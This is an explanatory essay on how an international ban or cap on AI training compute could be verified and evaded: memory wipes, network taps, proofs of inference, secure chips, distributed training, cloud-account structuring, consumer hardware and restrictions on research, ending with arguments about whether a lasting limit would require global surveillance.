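The hardware is not yet fast enough for this. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports early experiments by an engineering firm on Nvidia H200 chips. Extrapolating from these, wiping the working memory of a tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, which is manageable. Disks were much slower. A one-terabyte drive wrote at its advertised speed for roughly the first 12 gigabytes, then slowed sharply and took about 95 minutes in total. Amodo calculated that, at that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would need about a day. It did not wipe a full system, and writing to several disks at once might be faster.

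Four 43-minute wipes a day would take up 12 percent of an operator's machine time. A wipe every few minutes is impossible at this speed. The simplest improvement would be to keep disks out of the racks and load the approved model from a separate store.

Removing the disks would also settle a disagreement about how much data could survive. Amodo expects to reduce the storage that can't be wiped to less than one gigabyte. A July 2026 assessment of Plan A's verification methods interpreted the same results much less favourably, though its author claimed no special expertise. Drives have spare storage that a computer can't normally reach, and an owner who rewrote the drives' control software might hide more than 100 terabytes across a rack.

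### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

Traffic limits and wipes don't show what is in the data that gets through. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes how inspectors could check that data without receiving it. A splitter in the optical fibre sends a copy of the traffic to a small device called a network tap, which computes hashes of it. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre. Machines in that room run the declared model on the recorded prompt and check that it produces the recorded answer. The operator can't select innocent examples because the inspector chooses the sample, and any altered data would no longer match its hash.

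Inspectors can catch an operator who falsifies many outputs by re-running a very small random sample. If the inspector re-runs each output with probability *q* and the operator includes *k* false ones, the chance that the inspector misses all of them is (1 − *q*)^*k*. If the inspector checks one output in a thousand, an operator with 1,000 false outputs has a 63 percent chance of getting caught, and one with 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. These chances don't depend on the total number of outputs, so even a data centre that produced ten billion answers would almost certainly be caught after a few thousand false ones. Checking at this rate would use only about 1 percent of the data centre's computing power, even if the checking machines were ten times less efficient than the originals.

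This only limits cheating if each output involves a small amount of computing. Otherwise a single false output could conceal a large piece of a training run. It also requires re-runs that match the original exactly. *A system overview* argues that the operator can make this possible by recording the chip type, the exact weights, the software, the way the chips divided the work and the number of requests they processed together. Only the last of these changes constantly during inference. Running models so that their results repeat exactly need not be expensive, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5 percent. But prototypes still leave around 1 percent of output traffic in which an operator could hide data, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*

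A failed match would not prove cheating either, because a software bug or a cosmic ray can change a result. The two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating failures. Without one, a side that cheated could blame every failure on faulty equipment, or genuine faults could end the treaty.

The hardest choice is whether the inspector or the operator should own the machines that re-run the computation. If the inspector owns them, the inspector can read the program and trust the result, but the machines might leak what they process. Physical isolation might limit the leak to about a kilobit per second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to steal, but a 100-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take about 13 minutes. If the operator owns the machines, nothing leaks, but the inspector can't read the program and has less reason to believe the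 result.

*A system overview* proposes that the operator, the inspector and a third party each put their own computers in the sealed room. All the computers receive the same data, and the room releases a verdict only if they agree. The operator can watch everything that leaves the room. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent in devices that analyse radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passes.

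Taps also need physical security around them. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap on the links between racks misses data that stays inside a rack. A hidden cable or radio transmitter could also bypass the taps. The plans therefore include cameras, guards and surprise inspections of the equipment. Baker and colleagues add a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its declared design to check for hidden rooms.

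### Checking a program without seeing it

An inspector who can't read the operator's program might still be able to rule out training by checking how much data each piece of work needs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test. A workload is compartmentalised if it divides into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and limited computing. Inference naturally has this property. A machine that starts from a fixed model can reproduce an answer from about two megabytes of input, even for a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

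A frontier training run would not fit within the limits, because reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens takes about a million times as much input as an ordinary answer. The operator could try to disguise the run as many small pieces, but each piece would have to start from the current state of the training. For a large model that state is 10 to 20 terabytes, several million times more than the input to an ordinary answer. The inspector would learn only whether every piece stayed within the limits. Reuter and colleagues argue that no training method could pass, even one designed to. If they are right, the operator could re-run the work on its own machines, which would largely remove the risk of leaks. The result is so far theoretical, and the July assessment describes it as promising but does not settle whether it succeeds.

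Zero-knowledge proofs would offer similar privacy through cryptography. They let an operator prove to an inspector that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data it used. For example, an operator could prove that an answer came from an approved model while keeping the model's weights hidden. But the proofs are extremely slow to produce. *A system overview* describes one system that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens.

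Most researchers therefore consider these proofs impractical, but proving only a random sample of tokens takes far less computing power. In experiments for the July 2026 assessment, proving an output took over a million times as long as producing it. At that rate, an operator that reserves 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs can prove one token in a billion. An inspector who picks the tokens at random, after the model has produced them, would expect to catch the operator after about a billion false tokens.

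The assessment's original estimate was that a billion false tokens could smuggle out only a few gigabytes. A later correction raised this to tens of terabytes, because a false step can also hide data in the intermediate results that the model stores for each token. These take up about 30 kilobytes per token, or 30 terabytes for a billion tokens. The author still found this acceptable, but that seems too lenient for a strict training ban, since 30 terabytes is equivalent to 30 full updates of a trillion-parameter model, or 3,000 if cheats could compress their updates a hundredfold.

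How much computation the proofs need is also disputed. Another participant in the discussion had heard from specialists that each proof would have to cover all the preceding text, which could multiply the computation by 10,000. The author saw no reason for this, and they did not settle the point. Programming errors in such systems have also let people "prove" false statements.

A faster method provides less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) relies on the observation that two models with clearly different outputs also differ in their internal calculations. Checking for those differences takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method works only for inference and assumes that the approved model is known.

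Proofs about training are harder, but a treaty that allows runs up to a certain size might need them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that a developer publish hashes of its model design, data and starting weights before a run. During the run, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results while taps recorded the traffic between machines. The developer would re-run any step an auditor picked and prove that randomly chosen calculations matched the hashes. This could show that the run had stayed below a compute threshold.

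They estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mainly because training would have to be exactly repeatable. Producing the proofs would cost extra. They expect a working demonstration to take about three years and list thirteen problems that researchers still have to solve. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only part of their network for each token. This is a large gap, because many leading models depend on these techniques.

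### Secure processors

Another option is to have the chip report what it is running. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that signs a statement about the code inside it. The inspector sees the statement but none of the data. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the technology is mature and several cloud companies offer it, but Google and Amazon have not built it into their main AI services, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such feature. These companies could probably comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. A talk at FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending these features to whole data centres and adding tamper-evident cameras.

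Secure processors could work well for domestic laws, where the regulator has little reason to suspect the chip's manufacturer. They are a weak basis for a treaty between rivals, because researchers keep finding ways to break them and because China might suspect Nvidia of giving an American operator the keys to forge the chips' statements.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a mechanism added to AI chips that both sides could trust to check compliance automatically. Its design would be public, and it would resist tampering even by governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the idea is still in early design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom chips for verification to take six to ten years, and openly designed ones longer.

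*A system overview* recommends giving such chips low priority. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. A manufacturer can also sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope.

*notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests avoiding most of these problems by putting the chips in a shared data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each machine together. That would require much less new technology, but both governments would have to keep their chips at a site that neither controlled.

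### What works today, and who decides what counts as training

No one has yet demonstrated a complete system that could withstand a determined government. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes what may be the most advanced effort to combine several of these methods, a pilot that uses network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s.

| Method | What the inspector learns | Status in late 2026 |
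|---|---|---|
| Traffic limits | Amount of data entering and leaving | Parts available, full system untested |
| Memory wipes | Whether the memory was empty | Early hardware tests |
| Taps and re-running | Hashes and a verdict | Pilot under construction |
| Compartmentalisation proofs | Whether each piece of work stayed within limits | On paper |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | That a hidden model gave an output | Working but very slow |
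| Zero-knowledge proofs of full frontier training | That a run followed its declared plan | On paper |
| Trusted execution environments | A signed statement about the code | On the market, but vulnerable |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether the chip followed the rules | Early design |

Nearly all of this work is arithmetic and cryptography. The devices count bytes, time replies, compare hashes and repeat calculations. Ordinary software can do that, and it can be far less capable than the AI that the rules forbid.

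Deciding whether a program is allowed can require judgement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes a network tap that neither side has to trust, deliberately leaves this question out. If the rules allow only a fixed list of models and programs, a computer can compare hashes with the list. But if an operator submits new code, an inspector has to work out whether it trains a model, and the operator may have disguised it. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a perfect test for all possible programs. Inspectors could require operators to use a simplified programming language that is easier to analyse, and accept that they would sometimes reject harmless code.

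Inspectors also need judgement to check work unrelated to AI. They can quickly confirm that a machine has mined cryptocurrency, because the result is easy to check. A weather simulation is harder to confirm, although Baker and colleagues note that a big AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion on one. The line between training and inference may also become unclear, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that it may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models gain more of their ability from computing done while they are in use.

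Some of this review could be automatic. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' conference papers describes software that would examine training code privately and pass a case to people only when necessary. Other researchers have tried classifiers that infer the workload from power use and similar readings.

How often inspectors need to make this judgement depends on the rule. During a complete halt to training, experts could review each permitted program once and rely on hash comparisons after that. Under Plan A, they would need to review code much more often once research restarts, because the code would keep changing, although companies would publish most of it. Scher and colleagues do not require companies to publish the code for approved training runs, so inspectors would have to judge code that its owners want to keep secret.

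## When would home computers and researchers have to be watched?

Watching chip factories and data centres is enough as long as dangerous training takes thousands of AI chips in a few large buildings. Three trends could change that. Better methods lower the compute that a given capability needs, cheaper hardware lets more people get more compute, and new training techniques let developers spread a training run over many small sites. If these trends go far enough, inspectors would have to watch home computers and anyone who might discover and publish a better method.

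### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year, based partly on comparisons of models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

These averages may not apply to small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. From other papers, they estimated that the untested ones saved less than another factor of ten. The total gain would then be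 less than a hundredfold over eleven years, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that save more compute as runs get larger. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. At the scale of 2023's leading models, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and the leading models of 2023 had thousands of times more.

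If they are right, much of the apparently steady progress in methods really comes from more compute, which grew about fourfold a year for notable models. A cap on training would then slow algorithmic progress too. Similarly, the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that when compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast.

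The newest data are less reassuring. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). According to a calculation published by the evaluation group METR, this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). A METR employee thinks more efficient use of compute explains a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

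gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and quickly moved to larger runs. If so, the jump came from clearing a backlog, and the old rate could return. The loss figures alone can't show whether this is right, because loss falls both when methods improve and when a developer uses more compute.

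Pachocki wants companies to set common limits based partly on loss. Such a limit would not need updating every time methods improved, because loss measures the result of training rather than the compute used. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's curve. He supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out whatever a model later gains from reinforcement learning. An inspector also can't read it from a power meter or a chip count, and would have to test the model itself.

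Compute counts also miss some of these later gains. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Since then, developers have found ways to improve a finished model that take less compute. OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10 percent more compute than GPT-4o, but it scored 77 percent on a set of hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48 percent.

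Distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a larger one, is especially hard for a cap to control. An early example kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Epoch AI notes that rules typically count only the compute used to train the small model. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would let people keep existing models, so anyone could distill from a freely available one. The treaty sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but a home computer would take decades to reach it.

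### When a fixed cap stops working

If a capability takes *C* FLOP today and the compute it needs falls by a factor of *r* every year, that requirement will drop below a limit of *T* FLOP after ln(*C*/*T*) ÷ ln *r* years. The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, with hardware held fixed. A good home graphics card that sustains 4 × 10^13 operations a second performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, perform about 2.5 × 10^23.

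| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until it is below a 10^24 cap | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year | Years until one home graphics card can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

The middle row is close to the usual estimates for recent years. The slow row is about the most that small runs gained in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Rahman (2026) assumes the same rate in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* for a world that had adopted the draft treaty, after corresponding with the treaty's authors. Nobody has measured a sustained tenfold rate. It represents a world in which AI does most of the research, or in which the acceleration of 2026 turns out to come mostly from better methods and continues.

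The compute needed for a capability might also fall quickly at first and then more slowly, if methods save less compute in smaller runs. If it fell threefold each year down to 10^24 FLOP and 1.5-fold each year after that, the capability would come within reach of one graphics card in about 21 years, twice as long as in the middle row.

Better hardware shortens these times. Rahman estimates that AI chips have recently performed 1.37 times as many operations per dollar each year. If home cards improve equally fast, the ten years in the middle row become eight. He assumes hardware would improve 6 percent a year under the draft treaty, which reduces the slow row's 28 years to 24. Pooling machines matters more, since a thousand home cards that worked together perfectly could do the job in a year after only four years of threefold annual progress.

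The table also doesn't show how much compute a dangerous capability takes. If superintelligence would need 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, a thousand times more than in the example, every figure in the middle row rises by about six years and every figure in the slow row by 17. *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance* guesses, without any calculation, that compute caps would stop working in 10 to 20 years. That is plausible if threefold progress continues, but too pessimistic if a cap slows research as much as its supporters hope.

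### Training over ordinary internet connections

Ordinary training needs the very fast connections found inside data centres, because groups of chips exchange gradients after every step. Traffic limits on racks and satellite searches for large buildings both rely on this.

Low-communication training lets the groups work alone for longer. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for a set number of steps, perhaps 20 or 50. Each site then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites exchange these changes, average them, update the shared model and begin again. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the update in pieces while training continues. With the numbers also rounded to four bits, it needs a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet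 scale*.

Sites can also compress what they send. An update for a model with 160 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take about three and a half hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. If the sites compressed it 150-fold, it would take about a minute and a half.

The largest published training run based on DiLoCo produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Participants trained it over the internet with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the draft treaty's cap. The machines spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, so the slow connections caused little delay. The model matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, emphasises that the largest decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and that even this run used AI chips.

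Rahman, who works at MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty, examined how much further a wealthy developer could go in about two years. His paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, models a developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, so that none has to register, and connects the sites at 100 megabits a second.

| Limit to exceed | Unregistered sites | Hardware cost | Compute of an equally good run in one data centre |
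|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows that the method becomes wasteful at large scale. Copies of the model drift apart when many sites train them separately, and in most of the simulated runs this wastes more compute than anything else. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the developer trains a small one on far more data than is efficient. At California's threshold, the result is only as good as a normal run with a fifth of the compute. At the draft treaty's threshold, the penalty is small and a modest company could afford the run.

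The upper figures are uncertain. Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, and extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumed that the developer could find tens of trillions of words or word fragments of good training data, enough to avoid repeating any. But the result for the draft treaty needs only two sites and a model slightly larger than Covenant-72B, so it involves little extrapolation.

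A successful slowdown would also give cheats more time to train a model. A long training run makes sense only if a later run with better chips, better methods or a bigger budget wouldn't overtake it before it finishes. The longest sensible run is about four and a half months at current rates of improvement, and about two years at the slower rates expected under the treaty.

Watching internet traffic for such runs would affect nearly everyone and catch very little. Each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, while the average American household can download at 310. Nearly all traffic is encrypted, and a cheat can disguise a run's traffic by varying its timing and volume. Rahman rates this monitoring as very ineffective against both states and private groups. Capping everyone's bandwidth would work better against private groups, but he considers the burden on the public extreme.

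He recommends tracking the chips instead, with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Spreading a run over hundreds of sites takes far more people than running one data centre, so more people could report it. He would also add a memory limit to the draft treaty, which defines unregistered clusters only by their speed. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model. A limit of 1,280 gigabytes would force a cheat to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half.

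None of these measures requires watching ordinary households. A site with 16 H100s costs about $800,000 and draws about 22 kilowatts, which is a lot for a house but normal for a small workshop. Distributed training greatly increases the number of buildings where a violation could happen, but monitors would still need to watch only the people who buy AI chips.

### Jobs split between cloud accounts

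A developer could also rent the chips and divide the work between several accounts or companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. The developer could run the pieces one after another, passing the partly trained model from account to account, or run them at the same time and have them exchange updates, as in DiLoCo. It could also disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation or a chatbot service.

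Their method uses records that cloud companies mostly keep already, including what hardware each customer rents, how long it runs and how much data enters and leaves. Companies would check who their customers are and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, using code numbers instead of names. Nobody would need to read a customer's programs or data. Seferis and Fist conclude that this would probably catch all three kinds of evasion.

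The method depends on the favourable assumptions that fewer than ten companies could host frontier training and that companies in the United States, Europe and China would share their records. They don't share them now, which the authors regard as mainly a political problem. The authors also count the method as a success if it stretches an illegal run to three years or more, because legal developers would have moved on by then. During a long halt, legal developers would not move on, and a model that took three years to train in secret could still be ahead of everyone else's.

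### Phones, laptops and graphics cards

Home machines are much worse than AI chips for training because they have little memory and slow connections. The AI Futures Project estimates in Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's current phones and computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concludes that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist that many.

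That is convincing for a frontier model trained with today's methods, but the share of the world's machines needed would shrink quickly if methods kept improving threefold a year. After four years, training the same model would take about 0.1 percent of them. That is still several million machines, but criminals have hijacked networks of that size.

A strict cap is more vulnerable to home computers. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 770 good graphics cards a year, before any losses from slow connections, which could be large. Nobody has shown that home machines can complete such a run. One obstacle is that a large model does not fit on a home graphics card. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, has experimented with splitting the model between machines so that each holds only a part. According to Epoch AI, this lets consumer cards take part without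 limiting the model's size.

Plan A has a fallback in case consumer hardware becomes too plentiful. If production seemed likely to roughly double, governments could cap it and let manufacturers trade permits. They could also require new chips that can't train AI, without limiting how many are made. At current growth rates, and without an AI-driven economic boom, production would roughly double by the mid-2030s. The main attraction of this approach is that monitoring would stay at the factory. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, though laptops might cost more.

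But a trigger that counts only hardware would leave out algorithmic progress, which is the larger part of the problem. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about eight months of progress would help a cheat as much as doubling all the consumer hardware in the world. The production limit would have to tighten as methods improved, or some other measure would have to keep them from improving.

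Redesigning the chips may also be difficult, because graphics cards draw games with much the same arithmetic that trains AI. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* warns that it is very hard to write a technical definition that chip designers can't get round, and recommends that US export rules keep distinguishing chips by whether companies design or market them for data centres. That works for controlling sales, but people can still train models on gaming cards.

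A chip might instead contain a circuit that recognises training and shuts it down. *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance* argues that this would almost certainly fail. To protect the owner's privacy, the circuit could use only general readings such as memory use, and programmers could keep trying until they fooled it. Neither approach affects machines that people already own, which could go on working for years.

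Scher and colleagues leave open how their treaty would monitor consumer machines. Some desktop graphics cards sold for AI work already have perhaps a third of the performance of a data-centre chip, so the treaty would probably have to treat them as AI chips. Ordinary laptops are much weaker, and the treaty would guard against their use mainly by stopping researchers from finding methods that would make laptops dangerous.

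### Restricting research itself

Both plans therefore rely on slowing algorithmic progress, but by nearly opposite means. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Work on low-communication training would be an obvious candidate. Plan A would make companies publish their methods, so that they have less reason to invest in discoveries that rivals can copy, and would add regulation. But the chance to publish might also attract talented researchers, and one of the plan's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from the regulation.

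One critic of Plan A calls for restrictions on teaching and publishing about the most advanced learning algorithms. The critic cites Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI and is among those who worry about a method that would make superhuman AI possible on modest hardware.

This critic points out that the United States has restricted what experts may publish or teach about military radar since the Second World War, and that the rules on nuclear weapons are stricter. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, with criminal penalties for disclosure. Under the critic's version of such rules for AI, only researchers with a security clearance could learn about advanced methods, and American and Chinese officials would be permanently present in each other's laboratories. Research would slow drastically, which the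 critic considers most of the benefit.

The precedents for keeping research secret are weaker than they first appear. The Invention Secrecy Act works because inventors who want a patent have to show the government their inventions, but AI researchers can just put a paper online. Even nuclear secrecy has had gaps. In an online debate about such rules, one participant recalled a doctoral adviser's book from the 1980s with a whole chapter on enriching uranium with lasers. The chapter suggested future research but didn't mention the danger.

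Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous an AI was, or whether a company's argument for its safety was any good. He also raised the usual objections to restricting speech, though he was open to a stricter plan if there were enough political support and a way to reduce the harm. The critic answered that most people who still doubted the danger had already ignored plenty of evidence, so more openness would hardly change their minds.

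Secrecy could also make it harder for states to trust each other. The critic conceded that if the United States kept AI knowledge from foreign powers, they would respond by investing more in their own research. If the United States and China shared that knowledge only with each other, other countries would still have this reason to invest more, and either government could still cheat in secret. Inspectors also need to know the best methods in order to judge how many missing chips would be dangerous.

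How much a ban on publication would achieve depends on where progress comes from. The results of Gundlach and colleagues partly support both sides. The switch to transformers accounts for a large share of the efficiency gains they could explain, and Google researchers had published that design for anyone to use, so keeping one such idea secret could matter a great deal. But most of the gain appeared only in large runs, which inspectors can find by watching chips. Byrnes worries instead about discoveries that work at small scale, and past progress with language models is limited evidence about those. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan says he would worry more if there were a reason to expect the plan to greatly increase efforts to find such a method. Plan A might have that effect in its later years.

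Regulators might also be too slow. Another critic imagined an Indian company that publishes only a vague account of a new training technique. The American regulator, with 200 employees and a long list of other complaints, takes months to react, and by then companies elsewhere have copied the technique. This critic doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. Halving the threefold rate would still give society about 20 years instead of ten before one home graphics card was enough.

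The amount of monitoring depends on what the rule forbids. Officials could enforce a rule against publishing mainly by reading what people publish, and would not need to read private messages. One supporter suggested that the authorities would leave alone a computer scientist doing related work, but would visit one who published a way to double training efficiency. Officials would need to watch journals, conferences, websites and shared code in every country that could host them, and someone competent would have to judge which results were dangerous.

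A ban on doing the research goes further. The interviews and whistleblowers that Scher and colleagues would rely on could expose banned research in teams and companies, where people know what their colleagues are doing. But inspectors would be questioning a whole profession about its ideas, possibly for decades, and the number of people to question would grow as more learned the skills.

Chip monitoring would hardly help, because researchers can test many ideas on a small scale. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues used to compare transformers with LSTMs start at 10^16 FLOP, which a good home graphics card can perform in about four minutes. A government would have to log what home computers were running to detect experiments of that size, and read researchers' messages to stop them from sharing the results privately. Either measure would be pervasive surveillance, even if the government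 began with a short list of known experts.

A researcher who works alone and tells nobody would escape interviews and whistleblowers as well. As long as it takes a data centre to turn an idea into a dangerous model, that person would need chips and probably colleagues, which would give inspectors another chance to notice. Inspectors would lose that chance once a few home computers were enough.

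## Would a lasting limit need a global surveillance state?

If a few home computers can train a dangerous model, a government that wants to prevent it has to know what people do at home. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, built a case against long limits on this point. He was writing for an online debate in which, according to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), everyone thought AI was dangerous but the participants could not agree on what a pause meant. Barnett's argument has five steps:

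1. Better hardware and methods keep making advanced AI cheaper to train.
2. Eventually small groups and individuals all over the world can afford to train it.
3. Only intrusive monitoring can find actors that small.
4. Cheating pays so well that ordinary penalties won't deter everyone.
5. A limit that lasts for decades therefore needs something like a world police state.

Barnett thinks a long pause would eventually fail without a police state, though he admits that this depends on how well countries can cooperate. He does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He would accept one himself if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the evidence for that far too weak.

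### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Barnett's picture of such a state comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have such bombs.

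Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

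Two capacities would stabilise such a world. One is preventive policing that can stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act. The other is global governance that can make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, and AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom thought the system might soon cost less than 1 percent of world output.

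He does not recommend building such a surveillance system, and he gives no verdict on whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that a possible black ball is one real reason to strengthen policing and global governance, which people should weigh against the others. He suggests starting with the riskiest fields, by tracking key materials, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and improving whistleblower systems.

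Bostrom also warns that a full surveillance system would take years to build, so a society that waited for the danger to appear might finish it too late. The society could build the system early and leave it switched off, but he concedes that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

When a danger comes from states that have strong reasons to race or strike first, Bostrom looks to global governance and doubts that domestic surveillance would help much. He mentions AI as a possible example. That seems right as long as dangerous training takes a large data centre, and governments can then deal with the danger by inspecting each other's sites. Barnett's first two steps describe how AI might later become a danger that individuals can create by themselves.

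*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume that technology will keep developing. The first objection barely weakens Barnett's argument, because someone who trains a forbidden AI may only want to get rich. That also makes policing harder than in Bostrom's argument, which concerns acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. Many people would see nothing wrong with a neighbour training a model. The second objection is more relevant, since a compute limit is an attempt to stop one technology from developing.

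### How cheap could training become?

Barnett cites the human brain as evidence that training could become very cheap. He uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person of thirty has used roughly 10^24 FLOP. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could reach human level without breaking their ban.

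The brain shows that such efficiency is possible, but not when anyone will achieve it. The calculation also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before any individual started learning. A developer might need additional computing power for some equivalent of that process.

Barnett's argument about hardware is easier to check. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000 percent, to 11 times its old level, reversing that increase at the historical rate would take about 3.5 halvings (log₂ 11), or seven to ten years. Barnett concludes that a ban might provide only a decade of delay.

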